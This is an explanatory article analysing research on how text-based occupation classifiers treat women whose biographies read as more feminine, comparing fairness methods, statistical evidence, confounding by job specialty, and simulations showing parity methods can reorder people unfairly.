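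Under counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, a person should receive the same prediction as they would have if their gender had been different. A common shortcut for testing this is to swap the gendered words, as Krishna and colleagues do in their baseline measure. Scrubbing leaves hardly any words to swap, so a classifier could pass this test and still penalise a mention of a women's college.

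The full definition would also change whatever gender had influenced, perhaps including the woman's college, specialty and way of writing. This could reveal the penalty, but it requires a causal model of how gender affects each of those things. Cheng, Mackey and colleagues note that such models are rarely available, which is one reason they use a norm scorer instead.

### An audit by thirds of the femininity score

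Subgroup fairness is the easiest of these criteria to apply, since it needs only the classifier's decisions and the femininity scores. The auditor sorts the women in an occupation by femininity score, divides them into thirds and calculates the TPR in each third, then does the same for the men. The decisions should be the final ones, after any post-processing. Here is an invented result for 600 women and 600 men who are surgeons:

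| True positive rate | Least feminine third | Middle third | Most feminine third | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 82% | 71% | 60% | 71% |
| Men | 73% | 71% | 69% | 71% |

The TPR gap is zero, so the classifier satisfies equality of opportunity for surgeons. But it misses 40% of the women in the third with the most feminine biographies and only 18% of those in the third with the least feminine. With 200 women in each third, the 95% interval for this 22-point difference is about 13 to 31 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The men's difference of 4 points could easily be due to chance.

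The audit is much less useful in small occupations. With 45 women, each third would contain only 15, and the margin of error on a 22-point difference would be more than 30 points. Errors in the femininity scores also tend to shrink the measured difference by putting some women in the wrong third.

The thirds can also have equal true positive rates when r_c is clearly negative, for example if nearly all the women score well above the threshold. The classifier then favours less feminine biographies in its scores but not in its yes-or-no decisions. This matters if someone uses the scores to rank people.

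## What happened to the correlation when fairness methods were tested?

Separate thresholds leave the correlation unchanged, but methods that retrain the classifier change its scores and could reduce it. Cheng and Mackey tested both kinds on the Bias in Bios dataset. The cross-occupation correlation ρ stayed positive with every method. It fell most with the reductions method, but the resulting classifier also made many more errors. Most of the other changes in ρ were small enough to be due to chance.

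### The classifiers and the methods

Cheng and Mackey represented the text in three ways. For two of them, bag-of-words and averaged word embeddings, they trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of the 28 occupations. The third was BERT, a 2018 language model that represents each word according to the words around it. They trained it as a single classifier that chooses among all 28.

Reweighting, a pre-processing method, gives women and men equal total weight within each occupation, with the formula also used to train the norm scorer. Post-processing keeps the trained classifier and sets a separate threshold for each gender.

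The other three methods are in-processing methods, which change the training itself:

- Decoupling trains one classifier on women's biographies and another on men's. Someone has to know a person's gender to choose the right classifier.
- Reductions turn the fairness requirement into a series of ordinary training problems. If the classifier does worse for one gender, the next round makes errors on that gender more costly. This is the main in-processing method in Fairlearn, a Python package for fairness.
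- Covariance-constrained loss (CoCL), which comes from Romanov and colleagues, needs no gender labels. It uses the embeddings of people's names instead.

CoCL works by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

training loss = prediction error + λ × size of the covariance between name embeddings and the probability of a correct prediction

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. If the classifier is less likely to be right about people called Emily than those called John, the covariance grows and so does the penalty. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. Cheng and Mackey used λ = 2, which had given Romanov and colleagues their smallest RMS gap on this task.

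### Accuracy, RMS gap and ρ

| Representation | Method | Accuracy | RMS gap | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | Reweighting | 0.92 | 0.078 | 0.79 |
| Bag-of-words | Separate thresholds | 0.95 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Bag-of-words | Decoupling | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Bag-of-words | CoCL | 0.95 | 0.074 | 0.74 |
| Word embeddings | Reweighting | 0.94 | 0.061 | 0.77 |
| Word embeddings | Separate thresholds | 0.97 | 0 | 0.85 |
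| Word embeddings | Decoupling | 0.94 | 0.060 | 0.82 |
| Word embeddings | Reductions | 0.88 | 0.035 | 0.59 |
| BERT | Reweighting | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| BERT | Separate thresholds | 0.85 | 0 | 0.46 |
| BERT | Decoupling | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.48 |

The rows for separate thresholds also give ρ for the untreated classifiers, since thresholds don't change the order of the scores. No row gives the untreated RMS gap, so the results don't show how much of the gap each method removed. Romanov and colleagues reported an RMS gap of 0.111 on scrubbed biographies with a different classifier. If the untreated gap was similar here, decoupling with bag-of-words reduced it very little, to 0.10.

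A low RMS gap doesn't guarantee a low ρ, or the reverse. With bag-of-words and word embeddings, separate thresholds have the best possible RMS gap but the highest values of ρ. BERT with decoupling has the largest gap in the table (0.22) and a much lower ρ (0.48). With word embeddings, reweighting and decoupling have almost the same RMS gap (0.061 and 0.060) but different values of ρ (0.77 and 0.82). A company that chose a method by its RMS gap alone would learn little about social norm bias.

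Cheng and Mackey conclude that post-processing (separate thresholds) has the strongest association with gender norms. This is true for bag-of-words and word embeddings, but not for BERT, where reweighting has the same ρ as post-processing and decoupling has a slightly higher one. BERT's ρ is almost the same under all three methods, although the RMS gap ranges from 0 to 0.22.

Many of the differences between methods are too small to interpret. For bag-of-words with separate thresholds, the approximate 95% interval for ρ runs from 0.61 to 0.90, which includes the values for reweighting, decoupling and CoCL. A paired comparison might separate them, but Cheng and Mackey don't report one. The evidence of a difference is stronger for reductions, where the fall from 0.85 to 0.59 is about two standard errors on Fisher's scale even if we treat the errors as independent. A paired comparison would probably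 strengthen that result.

In Blumberg's article, De-Arteaga says that when a classifier has this bias, an intervention helps the people in the minority who best fit the majority's norms. This doesn't quite follow for separate thresholds. In the example of six surgeons, separate thresholds helped two women with fairly feminine biographies and left out only the woman with the most feminine one. More accurately, the people who least fit the majority's norms are the most likely to be left out.

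### Reductions and the cost in accuracy

The accuracy figures aren't directly comparable across classifiers. For bag-of-words and word embeddings, they are averages over 28 yes-or-no classifiers. Each biography belongs to only one occupation, so always answering "no" would be right 27 times out of 28 on average, or 96.4% of the time. An accuracy of 0.95 is slightly below that. BERT's 0.85 is a much better result, because always answering "professor" would be right only about 30% of the time.

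By this standard, the 0.88 accuracy for reductions is poor. If Cheng and Mackey calculated it on the whole test set of 99,335 biographies, the classifier made about 11,900 errors per occupation, compared with about 3,000 for separate thresholds. An average occupation has only about 3,550 people in the test set. Even if the classifier missed all of them, more than 8,000 of its errors would be people it wrongly placed in the occupation.

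This also affects how we interpret the small RMS gap. A classifier that predicts "yes" more often correctly identifies more of the women and men in an occupation, which can narrow the TPR gap without making the classifier any better at telling occupations apart.

Part of the fall in ρ could also be a side effect of tied scores. Fairlearn's version of reductions combines several classifiers by weighted vote. If the experiment used those votes as scores, many women would have tied scores, which can weaken the within-occupation correlation r_c.

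The results table shows reductions only for word embeddings. Cheng and Mackey acknowledge that the method required too much computation to use with BERT and that it reduced neither the RMS gap nor ρ with bag-of-words, but a reader who looks only at the table would miss that failure.

### How large was the effect?

ρ depends only on the order of the r_c values, so it can't show whether a method made them smaller. *Are You Man Enough?* (2021), an earlier workshop version of the research, calculated r_c with Pearson's correlation and then took the covariance between r_c and the share of women, which can show such a change. It explained that a correlation would not capture the range of the values.

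The covariance is hard to interpret by itself, but dividing it by the variance of the share of women gives the slope of the best-fit line:

slope = covariance of r_c and p_c / variance of p_c

The slope is how much r_c would rise from an occupation with no women to one with only women. The last column of the next table uses the slope to estimate the difference in r_c between an occupation that is 15% women, like surgeon, and one that is 90% women, like nurse. The estimate assumes the share of women has a standard deviation of 0.25 across occupations, which is plausible but approximate.

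| Representation | Method | ρ | Covariance | Estimated difference in r_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | Separate thresholds | 0.80 | 0.023 | 0.28 |
| Bag-of-words | Decoupling | 0.78 | 0.014 | 0.17 |
| Bag-of-words | CoCL | 0.74 | 0.021 | 0.25 |
| Word embeddings | Separate thresholds | 0.85 | 0.046 | 0.55 |
| Word embeddings | Decoupling | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.48 |
| Word embeddings | Reductions | 0.59 | 0.022 | 0.26 |
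| BERT | Separate thresholds | 0.46 | 0.021 | 0.25 |
| BERT | Decoupling | 0.48 | 0.021 | 0.25 |

If the line crosses zero halfway between the two occupations, the untreated embedding classifier has an r_c of about −0.27 for the male-dominated occupation and 0.27 for the other. In the male-dominated occupation, the woman with the less feminine biography would then score higher in about 59% of pairs, compared with about 54% for bag-of-words and BERT. These effects are modest for any one pair of women, but they could add up over many searches and applications.

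Several methods look different when measured by covariance instead of the correlation ρ. Decoupling barely changes ρ for bag-of-words but cuts the covariance by 39%. CoCL seems better than decoupling by ρ but is clearly worse by covariance. The reductions method roughly halves the covariance for word embeddings, which supports the fall in ρ.

BERT also looks worse by covariance than by ρ. Its ρ is much lower than that of bag-of-words (0.46 compared with 0.80), but their covariances are nearly equal. BERT's r_c values probably rise about as steeply with the share of women but are more scattered around the line, so the lower ρ alone doesn't show that BERT is less biased towards people who fit gender norms.

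Word embeddings, which the norm scorer also uses, have by far the largest covariance. Averaged embeddings may be more sensitive to gendered writing, but the classifier and the scorer may also share errors, which would inflate r_c. Shared errors can't be the whole explanation, because bag-of-words doesn't use embeddings and still has a ρ of 0.80.

### Why didn't reweighting and decoupling do more?

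The surgeon-and-nurse derivation predicts that both methods should work well. After reweighting, women have half the weight in every occupation, so p and q are both 0.5 and the factor that gendered wording applies to the odds becomes

(0.5L + 0.5) / (0.5L + 0.5) = 1

for any value of L. A hint that someone is a woman no longer helps to predict her occupation. Decoupling should remove the same incentive, since each classifier learns from only one gender.

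In the experiment, reweighting lowered ρ from 0.80 to 0.79 for bag-of-words and from 0.85 to 0.77 for word embeddings. It may have shrunk the r_c values without changing their order, but *Are You Man Enough?* didn't test reweighting, so there is no covariance to check this against.

Decoupling cut the covariance by 39% for bag-of-words, which suggests that guesses about gender contributed to the bias there. Cheng and Mackey also found that gendered words tended to have less weight in the surgeon classifier after decoupling. But the covariance fell by only 13% for word embeddings and not at all for BERT. If they scored women with the classifier trained on women, most of the association in those two cases probably has another source. For example, women in different occupations may write about different things, and a classifier can learn this without inferring anyone's gender.

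### Professors, including 21 with non-binary pronouns

Cheng and Mackey give r_c as a number only for professors and plot it for the other occupations. For women professors, when the classifier uses bag-of-words, r_c is 0.09 with reweighting, 0.10 with separate thresholds and 0.11 with decoupling. With word embeddings, it is −0.01, −0.02 and −0.01 respectively. The fairness method hardly changes the correlation with either representation, but feminine writing helps slightly with bag-of-words and makes no real difference with word embeddings.

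These values aren't a good guide to the effect in surgery or nursing. Professor isn't among the six most unbalanced occupations, so a classifier is less likely to associate it with either gender. The plots show r_c becoming more negative in male-dominated occupations and more positive in female-dominated ones. In Blumberg's example from surgery, the algorithm associated the word "empowerment" with women and was less likely to identify women surgeons who used it.

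Cheng and Mackey also tried to find out how the classifiers treat non-binary people, whom group measures based on "she" and "he" ignore. Most uses of "they" refer to several people, so they read a sample of 2,000 biographies to find those in which it referred to one person. Adding biographies that used other non-binary pronouns gave them 21 professors. There was no decoupled classifier for this group, so they ran both the women's and the men's classifiers on these biographies.

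The eight correlations for non-binary professors are too uncertain to show that the classifiers favour those with more feminine biographies. All were positive, from 0.29 to 0.36, but they come from the same 21 people, so they are not eight separate pieces of evidence. With 21 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.43 to be significant at the 5% level. Even for the highest value, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.69, which is compatible with no effect, with the 0.10 found for women, or with a strong association.

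The study would have needed about 85 biographies to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30. Even with more data, the norm scorer would be a problem because it learned only from "she" and "he" biographies. Its score places a non-binary person on a scale between women's and men's writing, which may not describe the norms that person follows or faces.

### Significance marks and changes between versions

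Some of the significance marks for professors don't fit the sample size of 10,677 women. The correlations of −0.01 and −0.02 are both marked as significant at the 1% level. The −0.01 can't be, and the −0.02 has a p-value of about 0.04, so its mark could be right only if the unrounded value were close to −0.025. In the 2023 journal version, Cheng and Mackey mention a correction for false discoveries, but that would raise the p-values and make the marks even harder to explain.

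The significance marks for the correlation ρ are mostly correct. With 28 occupations, a correlation of about 0.37 is significant at the 5% level and one of about 0.48 at the 1% level, and the marks on the main results agree with this after allowing for rounding. The one clear error is in a separate check that uses only words irrelevant to the occupation, where a correlation of 0.46 is unmarked although 0.43 and 0.44 are marked. This error does not change the main result.

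The results in the first table come from the preprint. Its accuracies and RMS gaps match those in *Are You Man Enough?* for every method in both versions except CoCL. CoCL's accuracy went from 0.96 to 0.95 and its RMS gap from 0.086 to 0.074, probably because of a new training run or a different setting. The comparison between ρ and covariance is therefore less reliable for CoCL than for the other methods.

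The journal abstract is also more careful than the preprint's. The preprint says that classifiers favour biographies that align with "masculine gender norms", while the journal version of Cheng and Mackey says "inferred masculine norms" and describes social norm bias as "frequently" a residual bias. Both changes fit the evidence, because the norms are a model's estimate and the size of the remaining association depends on the method and the representation.

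### No replication found

A limited search by title and by the term "social norm bias" found no independent replication. The research portal entry for Cheng and Mackey lists eight citations in the Scopus database, so the study seems to have had little follow-up. Some of the citing papers may contain related tests.

A replication should be fairly easy, since the dataset is public and the classifiers are small by current standards. Repeating the training several times would be especially useful, because the published results give only one value for each combination of method and representation. A second run with BERT might change ρ by more than the 0.02 that separates the three methods tested on it.

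## Does the correlation show bias, or the real content of the work?

The correlation probably shows both, but we can't tell from the published results how much of each. A woman surgeon may get a lower score because of how her biography presents her, or because it describes a kind of surgery that is hard to distinguish from other medical work. Cheng and Mackey tried to rule out the second explanation by training norm scorers without occupation-related words. The cross-occupation correlation ρ then fell for every classifier, staying clearly positive for some of the simpler ones but dropping close to zero for BERT.

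### Job-related words and specialties

Cheng and Mackey start from the position that a fair occupation classifier should have no association with gender norms, since career prospects shouldn't depend on gender. But they don't think it is discriminatory for a classifier to use the word "computer" to recognise software engineers, even though their norm scorer gives the word a weak masculine weight of 0.124. A woman who writes about computers will tend to get a higher engineer score and a lower femininity score, which pushes the within-occupation correlation r_c below zero.

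Weighting women and men equally within each occupation doesn't prevent this. If male software engineers use the word "computer" more often than female software engineers do, the word still counts as masculine.

Specialties cause a similar problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the gaps left after scrubbing may arise because women and men present themselves differently, or because they specialise in different things within an occupation. In medicine, women's share varies widely by specialty. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *U.S. Physician Workforce Data Dashboard 2026 Key Findings* reports that women were 39.2% of active US physicians in 2025, but 67.2% of those in paediatrics and 7.0% of those in orthopaedic surgery. Their share also varies among surgeons. *Understanding our thoracic surgery workforce* reports that women are 13% of general thoracic surgeons and 4% of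 cardiothoracic surgeons.

An invented example shows how this could affect r_c. Suppose these shares of surgeons and physicians use the word "pediatric" in their biographies:

| | Surgeons | Physicians | Effect on the odds of surgeon against physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20% | 40% | × 0.5 |
| Men | 5% | 20% | × 0.25 |

Among women, the word halves the odds of being a surgeon, so it is evidence about the job and not just a hint of gender. The norm scorer will still treat it as feminine, because more women than men use it in both occupations. Women who are paediatric surgeons will tend to have higher femininity scores and lower surgeon scores, which makes r_c negative.

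Specialisation could also produce a positive ρ. If women in male-dominated occupations tend to choose specialties that resemble female-dominated ones, as paediatric surgery resembles paediatric nursing, r_c will be negative in the male-dominated occupations. The reverse could happen in nursing. Calculating r_c for men wouldn't show whether bias or specialisation is responsible, because a classifier trained on scrubbed text gives the same text the same score whoever it describes. Either one would therefore produce a similar pattern among men.

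Even if the objection is right, the low scores are a problem. Everyone included in r_c for surgeons is a surgeon, so a classifier that misses the paediatric surgeons is making mistakes. But those mistakes may not show that it favours gender norms.

### Removing occupation-related words

Cheng and Mackey trained a separate norm scorer for each occupation, using only words that they classed as irrelevant to it. For surgeons, the procedure works like this:

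1. Compare how often each word appears in women surgeons' biographies and in all other women's biographies.
2. Make the same comparison for men.
3. Apply a chi-squared test to each comparison. The test measures how far the counts are from what we would expect if the word were equally common in both sets.
4. Correct the results for the large number of words tested.
5. Class a word as relevant if it is significantly more common among surgeons in both comparisons, and train the norm scorer on the remaining words.

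Comparing women only with women matters because surgeons are mostly men. Without this step, a word could seem typical of surgeons just because it is typical of men.

The correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with a false discovery rate of 0.05. It sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p_k ≤ 0.05 × k / m

The first k results count as significant. On average, no more than about 5% of them should be false alarms.

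About 40% of the words remained for each occupation. The new scorers predicted the right pronoun 61% of the time on average, compared with 68% for the original scorer. Their word weights had an average correlation of 0.58 with the students' word ratings, down from 0.68, so they still capture something about gender, but less accurately. The occupation classifiers didn't change and could still use every word.

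The procedure can leave job-related words in the norm scorer. Cheng and Mackey say they chose a false discovery rate that prioritizes removing these words. But the rate only limits the mistaken removal of words unrelated to the job. It doesn't limit how many job-related words stay in, and a higher rate would have removed more of them.

The chi-squared test also depends heavily on the number of biographies. Suppose a word appears in 6% of the biographies of women in an occupation and in 3% of those of 100,000 other women. With 500 women in the occupation, the chi-squared value is 15.3, which is highly significant. With 50 women, it is 1.5, which could easily be chance. The procedure would keep the word as "irrelevant" only in the smaller group. Many of the male-dominated occupations where the question matters most have few biographies of women.

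Finally, the definition covers only words that are more common in the occupation than elsewhere. Teachers and nurses may write "children" more often than surgeons do, so the definition could class the word as irrelevant to surgery, even though it could indicate that a woman is a paediatric surgeon. The classifier could also reasonably treat the word as evidence against "surgeon".

### What happened to ρ

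The table compares ρ under the original norm scorer with ρ under the new ones. It includes adversarial learning, in which the classifier trains against a second model that is trained to identify a person's gender from the classifier's predictions.

| Representation | Method | ρ, original scorer | ρ, occupation-irrelevant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | Reweighting | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Bag-of-words | Separate thresholds | 0.80 | 0.52 |
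| Bag-of-words | Decoupling | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Bag-of-words | CoCL | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Bag-of-words | Adversarial learning | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Word embeddings | Reweighting | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Word embeddings | Separate thresholds | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Word embeddings | Decoupling | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Word embeddings | Reductions | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Word embeddings | Adversarial learning | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| BERT | Reweighting | 0.46 | 0.08 |
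| BERT | Separate thresholds | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| BERT | Decoupling | 0.48 | −0.05 |

Cheng and Mackey conclude that the correlations are smaller but the trends are the same. All 13 original correlations are significant, but only five of the new ones are, including the unmarked 0.46 for CoCL.

Their conclusion holds for some of the simpler classifiers. With separate thresholds, which leave ρ unchanged from the untreated classifier, the approximate 95% interval is 0.18 to 0.75 for bag-of-words and 0.29 to 0.80 for word embeddings. The bag-of-words result is more convincing because that classifier doesn't share its representation of the text with the norm scorer. Separate thresholds still have the highest ρ for both representations. The claim that in-processing methods reduce the effect most is only partly right, since CoCL has a higher ρ than reweighting, and so does decoupling with word embeddings.

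The conclusion doesn't hold for BERT. All three correlations are close to zero, two are negative, and none is significant. This doesn't prove that BERT ignores gender norms, because the interval for separate thresholds (−0.41 to 0.34) includes moderate positive correlations. But the test gives no evidence of an effect in BERT beyond occupation-related words, and BERT is the closest of the three to the language models in use today.

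On Fisher's scale, ρ with separate thresholds fell by similar amounts for all three classifiers (0.52 for bag-of-words, 0.56 for word embeddings and 0.54 for BERT). BERT's ρ ended up near zero because it started lower.

The less accurate norm scorers may also explain part of the fall. Each occupation's scorer is now trained on its own set of words, so errors could differ between occupations and change the order of the r_c values. A simple control would be to train scorers on a random 40% of the words, or on few enough biographies to bring their accuracy down to 61%. If ρ stayed near 0.80, the fall would come from removing the job-related words. If ρ dropped to about 0.50, most of the fall could be noise.

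### What the decoupled classifiers suggest

Decoupling is another way to separate the two explanations, because inferring gender doesn't help a classifier trained only on women. Yet ρ stayed at 0.78 for bag-of-words and 0.82 for word embeddings. It fell only with occupation-irrelevant words, to 0.26 and 0.43 respectively.

The most likely explanation is that part of ρ reflects differences in wording between women in different occupations, though Cheng and Mackey don't draw this conclusion. For example, women surgeons may write more about operations, and women nurses more about caring for families. A classifier trained only on women would learn that difference, and a norm scorer could rate writing about operations as masculine and writing about caring for families as feminine.

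Another part of the correlation may still come from the classifier inferring gender. For bag-of-words, decoupling lowers ρ only from 0.80 to 0.78 with the original norm scorer, but from 0.52 to 0.26 with occupation-irrelevant words. We would expect this if the classifier infers gender mainly from words unrelated to the job. However, the second drop is only about 1.1 times its standard error if we treat the two values as independent, so it could be due to chance.

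The remaining 0.43 for word embeddings is harder to explain, because neither guesses about gender nor job-related words should contribute to it. Some job-related words may have stayed in the norm scorer, or the classifier and the norm scorer may share errors because they use the same embeddings. All of this assumes that Cheng and Mackey scored women with the classifier trained on women, which is how decoupling normally works.

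According to UT Austin's press release for the study, *Algorithms That Adjust for Worker Race, Gender Still Show Biases*, algorithms may favour people who more closely resemble masculine stereotypes. That description doesn't fit the part of the correlation that comes from job content. For example, a woman who writes about joint replacements because she performs them isn't conforming to a stereotype.

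### Comparing women in the same specialty

The most direct check is to label each biography with a specialty and calculate r_c separately within each one. In this invented example, four orthopaedic surgeons and four paediatric surgeons are all women:

| Specialty | Femininity scores | Surgeon scores, in the same order | r_c within the specialty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedic | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.85, 0.95, 0.80, 0.90 | 0 |
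| Paediatric | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.50, 0.60 | 0 |

Specialty accounts for the whole correlation. For all eight women together, r_c is −0.76, which on its own would suggest a strong preference for masculine biographies, but within each specialty it is zero. If r_c stayed clearly negative within specialties, the objection would be much weaker.

Broad specialty labels may not be enough, since people in the same specialty can do different work. *Trends in Gender Disparities in Surgical Experience* examined six operations in Japanese gastroenterological surgery. In 2023, women performed 13.6% of the appendectomies but 4.7% of the pancreaticoduodenectomies, which are much more difficult operations on the pancreas. Finer labels would capture such differences but leave fewer women in each group, making each r_c less precise.

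### Rewriting the style and keeping the facts

An experiment could change how a biography is written without changing what it says about the person's work. *It's How You Ask* (2026) uses a similar design for requests to language models. It takes features that linguists associate with women's or men's writing and has GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, add them to real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. These features come from earlier research and not from the dataset under study, so they don't depend on who has which specialty. For biographies, the test could work like this:

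1. List the facts about each person's work, such as employers, specialties, procedures and awards.
2. Have a language model write a more feminine and a more masculine version of the biography, keeping every fact on the list.
3. Have it write an ordinary paraphrase as well, to measure the effect of rewriting itself.
4. Ask readers to check that the facts match and that the two versions differ in style.
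5. Run the occupation classifier on every version and compare the scores for the same person.

If the feminine versions of surgeons' biographies score lower, job content can't be the reason. If the versions score the same but r_c is still negative in the original biographies, r_c mostly reflects facts. Family details need their own comparison, because a mention of a husband is a fact but isn't about the job. The experimenters could add or remove it without changing anything else.

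Changing the gender in a biography while keeping the facts the same is difficult in practice. In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) changed the gender in a numerical encoding of a biography and then converted the result back into text. One original described a Florida lawyer, Barry Wax, who handled "a variety of different issues". In the most strongly female version, the lawyer worked in family law, including child custody. Across many biographies, "developer" became more common when the gender changed from female to male. When it changed from male to female, doctors' titles often changed from "Dr." to "Ms".

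Some of these changes come from the conversion, not from gender. When Avitan and colleagues also converted biographies back into text without changing the gender, places and numbers sometimes changed. A classifier trained on those texts was right 81.5% of the time, compared with 86.4% for one trained on the originals. The test therefore needs an ordinary paraphrase for comparison.

Newer language models can edit more precisely. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, had Claude Opus change only the gender in attorneys' and paralegals' biographies. They averaged each classifier's predictions over the female and male versions. They tested this on classifiers trained on data in which gender almost perfectly predicted occupation, using biographies in which that link was reversed. In one training setup, averaging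 raised the AUROC for telling the two occupations apart from 0.27 to about 0.93.

These edits change gender and keep the style, whereas the test described above would do the opposite. The theory behind them also assumes that gender is unrelated to job content within an occupation. If women attorneys practise family law more often than men do, this assumption is false. Both versions of a biography would still mention custody cases, and averaging the predictions wouldn't remove the effect of those words. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (2024) similarly notes that swapping gendered words in the biographies dataset leaves other features that correlate with gender unchanged.

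*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the job posting instead of the candidate's text. Six language models rated candidates against postings written in agentic language, which stresses drive and independence, or communal language, which stresses cooperation. Women averaged 6.72 with agentic postings and 7.53 with communal ones, a significant difference. Men averaged 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that wasn't significant. This suggests that a posting's wording alone can change scores, but the experiment doesn't test whether a woman scores lower when she writes in a more feminine way. Finding a significant change for women but not for men also doesn't show that the two changes differ.

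### Causal models

A causal model would state the two explanations as separate paths:

gender → specialty → biography → score

gender → style → biography → score

r_c combines both paths. The graph that Matton and colleagues use has no arrow from gender to job content, so it leaves out the first path. With a graph that includes both, and good data on specialty and style, researchers could estimate how much each contributes.

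The causal graph is hard to justify because style and specialty may affect each other. For example, paediatric surgeons may write more warmly because parents read their biographies. Specialty labels and rewriting experiments are a more practical place to start, since they would provide some of the evidence that a causal model needs.

### Job content can reflect past exclusion

Even if job content explained the whole correlation, the correlation wouldn't necessarily be fair, because the work a woman does depends partly on what other people let her do. *Association of surgeons’ gender with elective surgical lists*, a study of surgeons in Florida, found no gender bias in how hospitals scheduled operations, since differences in the number of cases explained the scheduling pattern. But the study notes that this doesn't explain why women had far fewer cases. It cites evidence from Ontario that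 women surgeons received fewer referrals for procedures, mainly because male physicians more often referred patients to men.

Doctors may also respond differently to the same results when they decide where to refer patients. *New Patient Referral Patterns May Reflect Gender Biases in Orthopedics* describes research by Sarsons in which referrals to women surgeons fell more sharply after a patient died, and rose less after a good outcome, than referrals to men. A surgeon who receives fewer complex cases will have fewer to mention in her biography. The classifier may then give her a lower score because of a real difference in her work that resulted from other people's bias.

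De-Arteaga and colleagues connect this problem to compounding injustice, a principle from political philosophy. Under this principle, we have a general moral duty not to harm people through actions that are informed by earlier injustices against them and would make those injustices worse. Using accurate information about someone's work can therefore still be morally wrong.

The principle applies only where an earlier injustice helped cause the difference. Some women choose paediatrics because they prefer it, and we can't tell from a biography who chose freely and who met obstacles elsewhere. The purpose of the score also matters. A hospital hiring for difficult pancreatic operations has good reason to consider who has done them before, but a recruiter who only wants to find surgeons has much less reason to accept lower scores for women whose surgical work is less typical.

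## Can the correlation be reduced without treating other people unfairly?

The correlation can be reduced fairly only to the extent that the original ranking was wrong. Any method that weakens the link between women's scores and the femininity of their biographies has to move some women above others. This is fair to the women who move down only if they had ranked higher because of wording unrelated to the job, rather than because of their work. Most existing fairness methods reorder people without checking why they were ranked as they were, and some create a new preference for people who seem more feminine.

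### Hair length in a hiring simulation

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) simulated 2,000 job applicants. Employers in the simulation had hired on experience alone. An applicant with 9 years had about a 5% chance of being hired, and one with 12 years had about 99%. Men averaged 11 years and women 5, so employers had hired far more men. Women also had longer hair, which had never affected hiring.

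They then trained a classifier with a method that uses gender during training to bring the hiring rates of women and men together, but doesn't give the finished classifier anyone's gender. The classifier came close to parity, hiring women at 105% of the rate for men. Since it didn't have gender as an input, it relied on hair length. It rejected several women with 12 or more years of experience because their hair was short, and it hired several less experienced men because their hair was long.

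The averages in the simulation show how much hair has to count. They are 17.5 for women and 7.8 for men, in unspecified units. To make up for a six-year gap in average experience, each unit of hair must be worth

6 / (17.5 − 7.8) ≈ 0.62 years

A woman with 12 years of experience and a hair length of 5 then gets 12 + 0.62 × 5, or 15.1 points. A woman with 5 years of experience and hair of average length gets 15.9 and ranks above her. This calculation equalises average points rather than hiring rates, so the trained classifier's weights may differ. (The printed formulas give longer hair and more experience to the same group. This must be a slip, because it contradicts the description of the data.)

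If we treat hair length as a femininity score, the original classifier had no social norm bias, because hair length was unrelated to experience among women. With the weight above, the correlation between hair length and points among women applicants is about 0.7, so the parity method created the bias.

### The graduate admissions test

Lipton and colleagues found the same effect in data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Women and men had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers added bias by changing 25% of the women's admissions to rejections. They then compared an ordinary classifier with one trained for parity but blind to gender. Other information about applicants, such as country and research interests, predicted gender only weakly (an AUROC of 0.59).

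The parity method rejected 43 students in the test data whom the ordinary classifier would have admitted. Five of them were women whose other features were "male-like". Many of the students who gained a place were men whose features looked more like women's.

Five women are too few to show how often this happens, and most of the changed decisions were borderline. But the direction of the effect is a concern. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, explain that the method favours applicants in subfields that more women choose, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. It therefore penalises women in the subfields with the fewest women, although it is meant to help them. It could also encourage women to apply only where they are already well represented.

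Separate thresholds for women and men did better than the parity method by the study's own measure. The ordinary classifier admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate, and the parity method raised this to at most 77.6%. Separate thresholds raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with an additional accuracy loss of less than one percentage point. They also left the ranking of people within each gender unchanged.

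### Why the target is zero

In a male-dominated occupation, a gender-blind parity method tends to push the within-occupation correlation r_c upwards, because it rewards signs of being a woman. This helps while r_c is negative, but the method can overshoot. The six women surgeons from the earlier example show how, if we add a bonus for femininity:

new score = surgeon score + bonus × femininity score

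| Bonus | Order, highest score first | r_c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, C, B, E, D, F | −0.886 |
| 0.75 | C, E, A, D, F, B | −0.029 |
| 1.6 | F, E, C, D, A, B | 0.886 |

The largest bonus reverses the correlation without weakening it, so the classifier now favours women for writing in a more feminine way. Cheng and Mackey describe the ideal as an r_c of zero in every occupation. The cross-occupation correlation ρ should also be judged by its distance from zero, since −0.5 would be no better than 0.5.

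The new ranking can be unfair even when the correlation is near zero. When the bonus is 0.75, B falls from third place to last. If her original score reflected her surgical work, she has good reason to complain.

Reducing the correlation can also leave a large gap between women and men. In Cheng and Mackey's experiments, adversarial learning had the lowest ρ of any method with both bag-of-words and word embeddings, but it also had the largest RMS gaps (0.14 and 0.15).

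### When is reordering justified?

Goethals and colleagues give a precise condition. Let p(x) be the fair probability that person x merits a yes, and S(x) the score from a model trained on biased data. A decision rule is optimal if no other rule does better on either its true positive rate or its true negative rate without doing worse on the other. Their theorem on separate thresholds depends on whether the following holds for any two people of the same gender:

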